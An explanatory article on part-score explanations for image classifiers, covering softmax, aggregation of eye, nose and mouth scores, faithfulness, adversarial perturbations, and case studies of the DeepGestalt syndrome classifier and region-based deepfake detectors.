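# Explaining Image Classifications Through Scores for Eyes, Nose, Mouth and Other Parts

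## What a part score is and the three things it can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog and fox. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose multipliers (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so nobody can read them off, and the probability does little to explain why the program chose "cat". Some designers have tried to address this by having the system also print a short list of scores for parts of the image, such as eyes 0.9, nose 0.8 and mouth 0.7. Each number is a part score, which applies to one named region of the image and one class. Such lists appear in software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, in detectors of faked video and in programs that identify birds.

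DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used a picture of a cat to illustrate why people want lists like these. It launched a programme on explainable artificial intelligence in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the goal as systems that "can explain their rationale to a human user" and let the user foresee how they will behave. In the illustration, today's network outputs "This is a cat (p = 0.93)", and the user doesn't know why it chose that answer over another or when to trust it. Tomorrow's network also lists the animal's fur, whiskers and claws and shows an example of a distinguishing feature, so the user understands the choice. The same drawing appears in Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, under the heading "What Are We Trying To Do?"

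A number beside the word "whiskers" could mean any of three things. It could mean that the program found whiskers in the photograph, that whiskers alone would have been enough for the answer "cat", or that the answer would have been different without them.

### Logits, softmax and receptive fields

The last layer of a network gives each class a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

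p(class) = e^(logit of the class) / sum of e^(logit) over all listed classes

Exponentiating logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, even if the photograph shows a lorry. A class's probability can also rise just because another class's logit fell.

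If there are two classes, cat and not-cat, and the logit of not-cat is fixed at zero, the logit of cat is the natural logarithm of its odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.20, and a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 and a logit of 4.60. As the probability approaches one, equal increases in the logit raise it by smaller and smaller amounts.

A score labelled "eyes" may also reflect other parts of the image, depending on the receptive field, which is the area of the image that can influence a given value inside the network. In a typical image network, each value in the first layer depends on a small square of pixels, say 3 by 3. Each value in the second layer is computed from a 3 by 3 block of first-layer values, so it depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and each value in the third depends on 7 by 7. Most networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes the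 receptive field grow much faster. Deep in the network, a value at the left eye's position may also depend on the ears, the collar and the sofa. An eye score taken from that value would then include information from the rest of the image, a problem called context leakage. Giving the network only a crop of the eyes prevents this.

### Found, suggestive or decisive

A presence score measures the system's confidence that it found the part. A standalone score gives the class the model would predict from that part alone. A contribution score measures how much the part affected this classifier's decision on this image.

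*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which unifies 26 explanation methods in one framework, defines the last two meanings exactly. Write u(S) for the model's output when only the parts in the set S are available, and D for the set of all parts. Including a single part i gives u({i}) − u({}), its standalone effect when no other parts are available. Removing it from the full set gives u(D) − u(D without i), its contribution when all the other parts are available. The second formula describes a masking test, which hides a part and records the change in the class probability. A presence score comes instead from whatever component located the part.

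Both formulas require deciding what a picture "without" a part looks like. Some methods replace the missing region with zeros, some blur it, and others average over content from different images. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring doesn't fully remove a feature, since the output can still depend on it.

Suppose the system prints "mouth 0.4" for a cat looking out from under a blanket. As a presence score, this suggests that the blanket covers the mouth, and it has no bearing on the species. As a standalone score in a cat-or-not system, it is mild evidence against a cat. As a contribution score, it means that hiding the mouth would lower the probability of "cat" by 40 percentage points, which would probably make the mouth the most important thing in the picture. A high score like "eyes 0.9" is easier to misread, because it sounds favorable under all three meanings and readers may not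 ask which one applies. For the same face, the detector might be 0.99 sure that it found the eyes, a classifier of eye crops might give "cat" 0.90, and covering the eyes might lower the final probability of "cat" only from 0.97 to 0.95, because the ears are in full view.

Evidence about which part of a face matters can be suggestive without being decisive for human judges too. *Can you tell where in India I am from?* (2017) compared people and computers on judging someone's regional origin from a photograph of the face. Of the classifiers trained on single parts such as eyes, nose and mouth, those trained on the mouth were the most accurate, and their performance best matched the human pattern. This suggested that people rely on the mouth, but they might switch to other features when the mouth is hidden, or they might have been using a cue elsewhere in the face that correlates with it. The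 researchers therefore tested the mouth's role separately on people.

Two toy classifiers show that a part can have the same standalone effect and the same removal effect for different reasons. Suppose that in a set of comparison pictures the eyes and the nose each look feline half the time, independently of each other. The first classifier answers "cat" if either part looks feline. On a face where both do, the eyes alone raise the probability of "cat" from 0.75 to 1, a standalone effect of 0.25, but removing them changes nothing because the nose is enough. The second classifier requires both parts to look feline. On a face with feline eyes and a dog's nose, the eyes alone raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.5, also an effect of 0.25, and removing them changes nothing because a dog's nose already rules out "cat". Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses the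 same two functions with plain variables instead of eyes and noses, and calls the first case redundant and the second gated.

Oh then made a comparison with SHAP, a widely used method that gives each feature one contribution score, using real tables of data on wine, insurance charges, house prices and bicycle hire. Of the pairs of features with almost the same SHAP score, 45 to 57% acted in different ways. The percentages don't carry over to faces because the data were tables, not photographs, but I see no reason to expect that parts of a face with similar scores would differ less often, since the parts go together at least as closely as the columns of a table.

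### From three scores to one verdict

Now suppose three separate classifiers each receive a different crop of a cat's face and give "cat" a score of 0.9 for the eyes, 0.8 for the nose and 0.7 for the mouth. These are standalone scores, so the system still needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines them into one decision.

Averaging is the simplest method, and here it gives 0.80. *Local Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017) describes a system that cut each face into five horizontal strips, passed each strip to its own network and averaged the five outputs. The average classified 93.73% of the faces correctly, more than even the best single network, which was the one for the strip with the eyes.

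Multiplying the odds gives a very different answer, turning three moderately confident part scores into near certainty. The parts have odds of 9, 4 and 2.33, which multiply to 84 to 1, a probability of 0.988. *On the Product Rule for Classification Problems* (Cicconet, 2013) derives this rule by assuming that the classes are equally common beforehand and that the parts are independent of each other once the class is known. The second assumption is doubtful for faces, because eyes and nose from one photograph share the lighting, the camera and the animal's breed. If it fails, multiplication counts the same evidence more than once.

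Multiplying the odds also lets one part overrule the rest. If the mouth classifier mistakenly gave "cat" 0.001, the average would still be 0.57, but multiplying the odds would bring "cat" down to 0.03. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as a veto, which every member has under multiplication but not under averaging. A veto is useful if the parts' scores are reliable. When they aren't, averaging may be the better choice. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) cites an older comparison in which the averaging family of rules did best, apparently because errors in single scores affect it less.

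The assumption that classes are equally common matters just as much. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives the case of an event with prior odds of 4 and two forecasters who each arrive at odds of 8. Multiplying their odds gives 64, but the right answer for independent evidence is 16, because both forecasts already include the prior and the product counts it twice. In the cat example, if 80% of the training pictures showed cats, each part's odds would include a factor of 4. Two of the three factors would have to be divided out, reducing the combined odds from 84 to 5.25, a probability of 0.84. The mouth's score of 0.7, which a reader would take as support for a cat, would then be evidence against one because it is below the base rate of 0.8.

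Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, propose a way to separate these things. The final log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus a "weight of evidence" for each part, calculated given the parts before it. If the nose adds nothing once the eyes are known, it gets zero. The order matters, because the eyes would get less weight if the nose came first. The prior is listed separately, so people are less likely to forget it, though some of the ten machine-learning practitioners the researchers interviewed still struggled with the idea.

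### What the list leaves out

On the logit scale, multiplying odds becomes addition, so it is easy to include the effect of something besides the listed parts. Suppose the photograph was taken at a dog show, and the network has learned from its training pictures to associate that background with dogs. Let the background contribute −6 to the logit.

| | Probability of "cat" | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
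| Eyes | 0.90 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Nose | 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Mouth | 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Three parts together | 0.988 | 84 | 4.43 |
| Background | | 0.0025 | −6.00 |
| Whole image | 0.17 | 0.21 | −1.57 |

The three part logits seem to add up to 4.44 only because of rounding. Every listed part favours "cat", but the system outputs "not cat" with a probability of 0.83. The background here is whatever influenced the decision but appears in no part score. To work out that something worth −6 is missing, a reader needs the aggregation rule and the final probability as well as the list.

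This case at least looks odd, whereas a remainder that agrees with the parts goes unnoticed. If eyes, nose and mouth each scored a weak 0.6, they would together give 0.77, and a sofa worth +3 would raise that to 0.985. The parts would all point to "cat", as the verdict does, but most of the evidence would come from the sofa.

Even when the parts do add up, the size of each contribution depends on the baseline it is measured from. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, study naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds one log-odds term per feature. With two classes, a feature's Shapley value, the quantity SHAP is built on, equals its log-odds term minus the average of that term over a reference population. So if the mouth term averaged 1.2, this cat's 0.85 would become a Shapley value of −0.35, though both figures correctly describe the same sum.

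### Faithful and merely convincing

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation is the model's actual reasoning. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives an example from image classification, where whiskers and a tail are a sensible explanation for "cat" even if the model relied on texture patterns.

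Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to use proxies because they cannot observe a model's decision process directly, and that different proxies may capture different aspects of it. Systems that add up part scores are a partial exception, because anyone can inspect the final addition, but how each score came about remains as obscure as before. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that a check be able to refute the explanation, and notes that some explanation methods give the same output even after someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. A part list can easily meet this requirement. If the list credits the eyes with 2.2 logits, removing the eyes should lower the total by about 2.2, and if the total hardly changes, the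 list is wrong about the eyes.

### Small changes made on purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an image that alters a model's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such changes can work even when the model is only a weighted sum. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε can raise the values with negative weights and lower those with positive ones, so that every change lowers the sum. With n input values and an average absolute weight of m, this sum, the logit, falls by ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

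A 30 by 30 pixel colour crop of the eyes has 2,700 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the average absolute weight is 0.1, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 2,700 = 2.7. Each change is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The logit for the eyes falls from 2.20 to −0.50, and their score for "cat" falls from 0.90 to 0.38. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have a magnitude of 0.1, changes with random signs typically move the logit by about 0.05, and the score stays very close to 0.90.

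Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That change is far larger than the one in the example above, but the digits are still legible. Deep networks aren't linear, but they are close enough for the same method to work, with the gradient (the direction in which each pixel moves the output) in place of the weights. More recently, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found across many image sets and network designs that adversarial examples get easier to construct as the number of input values grows. It is still unclear whether the main cause is the geometry of large inputs or the networks themselves.

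A list of part scores does not by itself protect against attacks. If an attacker applies the same shift of 2.7 to all three crops, the scores fall to 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and all three count against a cat that is still visible in the picture. Where the background affects the verdict, an attacker can also flip the verdict by changing only the background, which leaves the part scores at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

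Some of the many proposed defences use parts, for example by rejecting an image if the eyes and the mouth disagree. This rule may well catch an attack designed without knowledge of it, because the attack may ruin the eyes and leave the mouth unchanged. That is little evidence that the defence works, since the next attacker can try to make the parts agree. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) requires that the attacker construct it after the defence is completely specified, restricted only by the threat model, which states the limits on what an attacker may do. The paper also recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, each has a success rate of only 50%, but together they defeat the defence on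 every image.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why this is necessary. Existing attacks were tuned against existing defences, so they may fail against a new defence only because they don't suit it, even though just as many harmful perturbations remain. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and must be tailored to each defence by hand.

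Some defences hold up. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences against conspicuous printed patches and found that one called PAD remained robust under adaptive attack, while another, SAC, was easy to bypass. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training set, as another defence that holds up, but it scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Other methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only changes too small for a person to notice.

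## DeepGestalt: a separate syndrome classifier for each region of the face

Clinical geneticists often get their first clue to a rare syndrome from the patient's face. Someone with Williams syndrome, for example, may have a wide mouth, a full lower lip and a long groove between the nose and the lip. But many syndromes are so rare that even a specialist may never have seen a case, and a diagnosis can take years. Face2Gene, an application from the Boston company FDNA, takes an ordinary photograph and returns a list of syndromes with similar facial features. It analyses the photograph with a program called DeepGestalt, named after the geneticists' word for the overall impression of a face. Despite the name, DeepGestalt works much like the three imaginary cat classifiers above. Separate networks each classify one crop of the face, and the program averages their outputs.

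### From photograph to ranked list

*DeepGestalt* (Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues, 2018) describes a pipeline in which a neural network first finds the face in the photograph. Nine of the paper's eleven authors were employees or advisers of FDNA. Another program marks landmarks on the face, starting with a few and building up to 130, and uses them to bring the face into a standard position. The software then cuts out overlapping regions: the eyes, the nose, the middle of the face from ear to ear, the upper half, the lower half and the full face. It scales each crop to 100 by 100 pixels and removes the colour. The published results include no crop of the mouth alone, so the closest substitute for a mouth score is the score for the lower half.

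Each crop goes to its own network. Face recognition systems learn from hundreds of thousands or even millions of photographs. Rare syndromes have far fewer, so the team trained each network in two stages. It first learned to tell 10,575 people apart from 494,414 ordinary photographs, then to tell syndromes apart from 26,190 photographs of patients. The team also rotated, shifted and zoomed the training crops slightly at random. Without these changes the networks soon memorised their training pictures, especially the networks that saw only part of a face. Random changes may make a network more tolerant of careless photography, but they don't test how it handles small changes that someone has chosen deliberately.

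The last layer of each network applies softmax to the logits of 216 syndromes, so each region, such as the eyes, gets its own 216 scores that sum to one. DeepGestalt averages the regional scores for each syndrome and sorts the syndromes by their averages. Gurovich and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, although averaging allows one region with a very high score to outweigh several with middling scores.

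The eye network receives only the eye crop, so little context can leak in from the rest of the face. Some may still leak in, because the software aligned the crop using landmarks from the whole face, and the size and position of the eyes within the crop could carry some information about the face's proportions.

### Accuracy region by region

For the main test, the team used 502 photographs of clinical cases that doctors had uploaded to Face2Gene, covering 92 of the 216 syndromes. They ran each regional network separately and counted how often the correct syndrome was among the five it scored highest.

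| Region | Correct syndrome in the top five |
|---|---|
| Eyes | 60.4% |
| Lower half of the face | 62.2% |
| Nose | 64.9% |
| Middle of the face, ear to ear | 69.9% |
| Upper half of the face | 71.1% |
| Full face | 77.5% |
| All regions combined | 83.7% |

For comparison, the team shuffled the correct diagnoses among the photographs a million times. The combined model's top five then included the shuffled diagnosis only 10.4% of the time on average. Even the classifier that saw only the eyes did far better than that, so a small grey crop of the eyes holds a good deal of information about which syndrome a patient has.

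Gurovich and colleagues take the combined model's lead of six percentage points over the full face as a sign that the regions hold complementary information. That may be right, but the full-face crop already includes the eyes, nose and mouth, so the lead needs some other source. One possible source is magnification, because an eye crop at 100 by 100 pixels can show the eyelids in finer detail than a whole face at the same size. Another is averaging, which tends to cancel out the individual errors of separately trained networks, even if they all receive the same crop. An average of six full-face networks would have been a useful baseline, but the table compares the combined model only with single regions.

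The percentages also describe the whole set of photographs, so they don't show how the regions performed on any one of them. The eye and nose networks must both have succeeded on at least 25% of the photographs, because their success rates add up to 125%, and they may both have succeeded on as many as 60%. If the overlap was 25%, at least one of the two networks was right about every photograph, whereas an overlap of 60% would mean that the eye network never succeeded where the nose network failed. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning* (Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues), the clinical test set includes only 375 people, so the photographs aren't all independent cases.

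Even if a doctor had a patient's own regional scores, they would not fully explain the decision. Suppose the six networks gave a child these scores for Noonan syndrome: eyes 0.10, nose 0.50, middle 0.40, upper half 0.20, lower half 0.60 and full face 0.60. The average is 0.40. The eye score is about 20 times the 0.005 that an undecided network would give each of the 216 syndromes, so the eyes alone point quite strongly towards Noonan syndrome. Yet dropping the eye network from the average would raise the score to 0.46. The eyes also appear in the upper-half and full-face crops, and probably in the strip from ear to ear. If the networks for those crops rely on the eyes, covering the child's eyes in the photograph could lower the score well below 0.40.

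### No class for an unaffected face

All 216 classes are syndromes, and there is no class for a healthy face. Each region's network must therefore divide its whole probability among these syndromes, even if the child has no syndrome or has one that isn't on the list.

Softmax makes this worse because its output depends only on the differences between the logits. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, subtracting 10 from every logit would divide every exponential by the same number and leave the probabilities unchanged. A face that matches all the syndromes badly can therefore get the same scores as a face that matches them all well. A network can still learn to spread its probability over many syndromes for a healthy face, but the second stage of training included no healthy faces to learn this from.

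*Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)* (Pantel, Hajjir and colleagues, 2020) tested DeepGestalt on photographs of 323 patients, 19 for each of 17 syndromes, and 323 controls matched to them by age, sex and ethnicity. The controls had no known syndrome, and physicians in medical genetics saw no sign of one in their faces. DeepGestalt included the correct syndrome in its first ten suggestions for 91% of the patients, which was as good as its makers had reported. For the controls, its list of 30 suggestions included Fragile X syndrome 82% of the time, and 17 different syndromes each appeared on more than half of the lists.

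A syndrome's appearance among DeepGestalt's first ten suggestions can be weak evidence that a patient has it. DeepGestalt listed Fragile X for all 19 patients who had it. If it always lists Fragile X for people with the syndrome and also lists it for 82% of healthy people, its appearance multiplies the odds of Fragile X versus no syndrome by 1/0.82, or 1.22. A doctor who thought the odds were 1 to 100 should now think they are 1.22 to 100. DeepGestalt also listed Treacher Collins syndrome for all 19 patients who had it, but very rarely for controls, so its appearance on the list is strong evidence.

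The top score helps somewhat to distinguish patients from controls. It averaged 0.47 for patients and 0.27 for controls, but the ranges overlapped heavily, with some controls scoring as high as 0.85 and some patients as low as 0.08. Pantel and colleagues summarise the separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. The top score had an AUROC of 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

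They then trained a linear support vector machine on DeepGestalt's output. This second classifier gives each syndrome a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Its input was the 30 scores on the list, with zeros for all other syndromes. This raised the AUROC to 0.89, which makes sense because such a classifier can learn that a moderate score is normal in a healthy face for Fragile X but not for Treacher Collins. It was least successful with syndromes that DeepGestalt often suggests for healthy people, and recognised only 7 of the 19 patients with Klinefelter syndrome, which has no commonly observed facial features.

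At its standard threshold, the second classifier flagged 75.5% of the patients and 13.6% of the controls. That is a clear improvement, but the study had equal numbers of patients and controls. If only one person in twenty had a syndrome, then out of 1,000 people the classifier would flag about 38 of the 50 who are affected and 129 of the 950 who aren't, so more than three quarters of the people it flagged would not have a syndrome.

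People use the technology even on faces that don't look unusual to them. A doctor on FDNA's blog recommends this: "Even when I don't suspect a syndrome, I take a photo and check." FDNA also offers parents a free photo check at home, warning that it is not a diagnosis. Pantel and colleagues recommend showing users the false-positive rate of every suggested syndrome. Users would then at least know that the technology suggests Fragile X for almost everyone.

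Four years later, *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* (Reiter, Pantel and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the pattern in a larger test, using 4,473 photographs of patients with 486 syndromes and the same 323 controls. A newer version of DeepGestalt separated patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.73, practically the same as before. This time the most frequent false suggestion was Angelman syndrome, which appeared for 83% of the controls and 72% of the patients who had some other syndrome. Across the syndromes, false-suggestion rates for healthy people and for patients had a correlation of 0.88, so a frequent suggestion may reflect a general tendency of the system more than anything in the particular face.

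GestaltMatcher, a successor to DeepGestalt, had an AUROC of only 0.55. It compares the new face with photographs of individual patients, so it can suggest syndromes too rare for a class of their own. It needs no softmax over syndromes, but it has much the same problem, because if every stored photograph shows a patient, the closest match to a healthy face is also a patient. D-Score, which FDNA built to tell faces with signs of a syndrome from those without, reached 0.86. However, healthy people's scores rose with age, and healthy males scored higher than healthy females. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome* (2025) notes that D-Score's designers trained it to work only on children.

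Another possible remedy is to add "unaffected" to the list of classes. *Region-based Saliency Explanations on the Recognition of Facial Genetic Syndromes* (Sümer, Waikel and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on 11 syndromes and 228 unaffected faces. About 30% of the faces it classified as unaffected had a syndrome. The extra class lets the network reject all 11 syndromes, but it still has to learn what an unaffected face looks like, and 228 photographs are probably too few.

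DeepGestalt's list has grown to more than 350 syndromes. del Rincón, Gil-Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis*, used it on 14 people with Schuurs–Hoeijmakers syndrome, a very rare disorder of brain development. It ranked the correct syndrome first for six people and among the first ten for 13. Among those 13, the median score for the correct syndrome was 0.30, barely above the 0.27 that healthy controls averaged for their top suggestion in 2020, although the software versions differ. A doctor who dismissed scores as low as those of many healthy children would have missed several of these diagnoses.

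### What Face2Gene shows the clinician

The regional scores exist inside the program, but clinicians apparently don't see them. *The Approach to a Child with Dysmorphic Features*, a review for paediatricians, describes a ranked list of 30 syndromes, with a bar showing each one's similarity to the patient from low to high. In *Evaluating Face2Gene as a Tool to Identify Cornelia de Lange Syndrome* (2020), the levels are high, medium and low. del Rincón and colleagues report one "gestalt score" for each syndrome. None of these accounts mentions a separate number for the eyes, the nose or any other region. Doctors can also enter other symptoms, and FDNA lets them sort the results by facial analysis alone, but this option doesn't separate one part of the face from another.

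Reiter and colleagues warn that the gestalt score is easy to mistake for a probability. Face2Gene seems to rescale the averaged softmax scores before displaying them. Most of the top 30 scores that Reiter and colleagues report lay between 0.05 and 0.5, and the most common value for healthy faces was about 0.1. Thirty scores of 0.1 add up to 3, but softmax scores can't add up to more than 1, even after averaging. If Face2Gene does rescale the scores, even a doctor who obtained all the regional scores couldn't reproduce the number on the screen without knowing the conversion.

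Doctors can see information about regions only as a heat map. The Cornelia de Lange study shows the patient's photograph above a composite "mask" of the syndrome's typical face, with a halo from red to blue over the areas where they overlap. *First Italian experience using the automated craniofacial gestalt analysis* (2022) uses the same function and likewise describes the hot colours as marking overlap between faces. FDNA presents the heat maps as visual references for why DeepGestalt matched a syndrome. This is a stronger claim, because a region can resemble the typical face without having much effect on the ranking.

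According to the supplement by Gurovich and colleagues, the software makes the map by working backwards through the network from the score of one chosen syndrome to find how strongly each pixel affects that score. It then combines the result with "some prior knowledge on the facial areas". In their example, the map highlights the corners of the eyes, the groove above the lip and the mouth, where the chosen syndrome typically shows. If the prior knowledge includes where syndromes usually show, some of this agreement comes from that knowledge and not from the network. Gurovich and colleagues caution that users can't interpret the output as specific facial features.

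GestaltMatcher's team is more cautious about such maps and makes them only on request. Its help page warns that they can be inconsistent, because tracing a result back through the network may amplify noise, and that they often highlight the nose. The team is working on a tool that would instead describe facial features in standard medical terms. A doctor could check these descriptions against the patient more easily, but a correct description of a broad nose wouldn't show that the nose influenced the ranking.

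### Holding information and using it

A region may hold plenty of information that a classifier of the whole face doesn't use. Sümer and colleagues tried to measure how much their own classifier uses each region. They ran 15 variants of several saliency methods, which estimate how much each pixel matters to the predicted class. For each variant, they rescaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and averaged them over the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Each variant therefore gives three numbers per photograph, meant as contribution scores, much like the list "eyes 0.9, nose 0.8, mouth 0.7".

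The researchers then tested whether these numbers differed between patients and unaffected people. For Williams syndrome, the eye score differed significantly in 9 of the 15 variants and the mouth score in 11. For Kabuki syndrome, the eye score differed significantly in only 2, even though clinicians had noted unusual eye features in most of the Kabuki photographs. Sümer and colleagues suggest that some important eye features are too fine to show in photographs of ordinary quality.

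They also argue that an explanation can't be faithful if it gives a region similar importance in patients and unaffected people. This seems too strict. Each score measures a region's importance to the class the network predicted, and a network might rely on the eyes as much to classify a face as unaffected as to classify it as Kabuki syndrome. The eyes would then be decisive in both groups, with the same score. The weak result for Kabuki syndrome may therefore come from a classifier that makes little use of the eyes, from saliency methods that fail to detect their use, or from equal use in both groups.

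Hiding a part is a more direct test, and the study of Indian faces mentioned earlier did this with people. *Are you from North or South India?* (Katti and Arun, 2017), another version of the same paper, reports that 129 participants correctly judged whether a face came from North or South India only 63.6% of the time. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the distances between landmarks within a single part. The mouth classifier was right 56% of the time, the nose classifier 53% and the eye classifier 51%, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding the eyes, the nose and the outline of the face to the mouth didn't improve on 56%. The classifiers matched the human pattern of easy and difficult faces only weakly, with correlations of 0.20 for the mouth, 0.15 for the nose and 0.14 for the eyes.

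Like this first step, DeepGestalt's region table reports how well a classifier does with one part of the face alone. Katti and Arun then tested 24 new participants on faces with a band of the same height over the eyes, the lower nose or the mouth. Accuracy was 65.8% with nothing covered, 63.6% with the eyes covered, 61.1% with the lower nose covered and 59.8% with the mouth covered.

The order matches the classifiers' predictions, but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Hiding the mouth reduced people's accuracy significantly more than hiding the eyes. The difference between mouth and nose was small enough to be chance (p = 0.335), although people took longer to answer when the mouth was hidden. Katti and Arun conclude that people depend on the mouth more than on the eyes or the nose, but the comparison with the nose rests mainly on response times. The effects of hiding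 each part also differed less than the part classifiers would suggest. The nose classifier was only three points better than guessing, yet covering the lower nose reduced people's accuracy by almost five points. The classifier used only distances between landmarks, while the band also hid shading and texture, which people may have used.

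## Deepfake detectors that judge the eyes, nose and mouth separately

A deepfake is a picture or video in which software has altered a person's face or replaced it with someone else's. Deepfake detectors classify pictures and videos as real or fake. Some have a separate network for each region of the face, as DeepGestalt does for syndromes, and can produce a list such as "eyes 0.2, nose 0.3, mouth 0.9", where each number is the probability of "fake" for that region.

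Most of these networks learn from pictures in which the whole face is fake, so the mouth score rates the whole picture, judged from the mouth alone. A high score for the mouth and a low one for the eyes therefore don't show that someone altered only the mouth. If the software replaced the whole face but made fewer mistakes around the eyes, the eyes will get a low score although they are just as fake as the mouth.

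### Error rates by region and by generation of fakes

Tolosana, Romero-Tapiador and colleagues (2020), in *DeepFakes Evolution*, trained a separate detector for each facial region in each of four video collections. They used 68 facial landmarks to find the eyes, nose and mouth, then kept one region at a time and blacked out everything else. A fourth region, "rest", was the face without the other three. The pictures kept their original size, so small regions were not enlarged, unlike those in DeepGestalt's crops.

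Two of the collections, UADFV and FaceForensics++, contain first-generation fakes, which often have visible edges or mismatched skin colours. Celeb-DF and a preview of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) contain more realistic second-generation fakes. The table gives equal error rates for a network design called Xception. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real videos it wrongly flags. Guessing would give 50%.

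| Collection | Whole face | Eyes | Nose | Mouth | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV (first generation) | 1.0% | 2.2% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| FaceForensics++ (first) | 3.3% | 14.2% | 22.0% | 13.8% | 22.4% |
| Celeb-DF (second) | 28.6% | 29.4% | 38.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| DFDC preview (second) | 17.6% | 23.8% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 29.9% |

The eyes were the most useful region except in FaceForensics++, where the mouth did slightly better. Tolosana and colleagues attribute this to blurred teeth and mismatched lips. Edges and colours in the rest of the face revealed many UADFV fakes, but this region was the least useful in the other three collections. The "eyes" region also includes the eyebrows and extends to landmarks on the outline of the face, so its advantage may come partly from its size.

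Some of these detectors may have learned to recognise people instead of fakes. All 49 fake videos in UADFV show the face of the actor Nicolas Cage, so a network could do well just by recognising his eyes. This might explain why a second design, the Capsule Network, had an error rate of 0.28% with the eyes but 2.00% with the whole face. Tolosana and colleagues measured the effect directly on Celeb-DF. When the same people appeared in training and testing, Xception's error rate fell from 29.4% to 12.1% for the eyes and from 39.4% to 17.8% for the mouth, so the scores such a detector gives these parts partly depend on who the person is.

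### How DefakeHop joins the eyes and the mouth

Tolosana and colleagues suggested combining the regions but didn't try it. *DefakeHop* (Chen, Rouhsedaghat and colleagues, 2021) combines them using at most 42,845 parameters, compared with about 22.8 million in Xception. It scales each face to 128 by 128 pixels and cuts out 32 by 32 patches around the left eye, the right eye and the mouth. Three stages of small filters then process each patch. The filters come from a variant of principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation among the training patches. For each filter's output, a simple classifier estimates the probability that the video is fake, and another classifier combines these estimates into one probability for the patch.

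DefakeHop classifies each frame by joining the probabilities for the three regions in that frame, the three frames before it and the three after it. This gives 21 numbers if each region has one probability per frame. A final classifier turns them into a probability for the frame, and the video's score is the average of these frame probabilities.

The final classifier consists of 100 decision trees, each of which applies up to six tests in sequence. A tree might test whether the mouth's probability is above 0.7 and, if so, whether the left eye's is above 0.4. The same mouth score can therefore count for more or less depending on the eyes. DeepGestalt averages its regional scores, so anyone who had them could repeat the last step by hand, but here they would also need the trees to get from the part scores to the verdict.

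Such a rule could be useful if only one region is fake. If each eye scores 0.1 and the mouth scores 0.95, the average is 0.38, which suggests a real face. A tree can learn to classify the face as fake from the high mouth score alone, but only if the training set contains such fakes. In ordinary face swaps all three patches are fake, so the trees may instead learn to rely on agreement between the scores.

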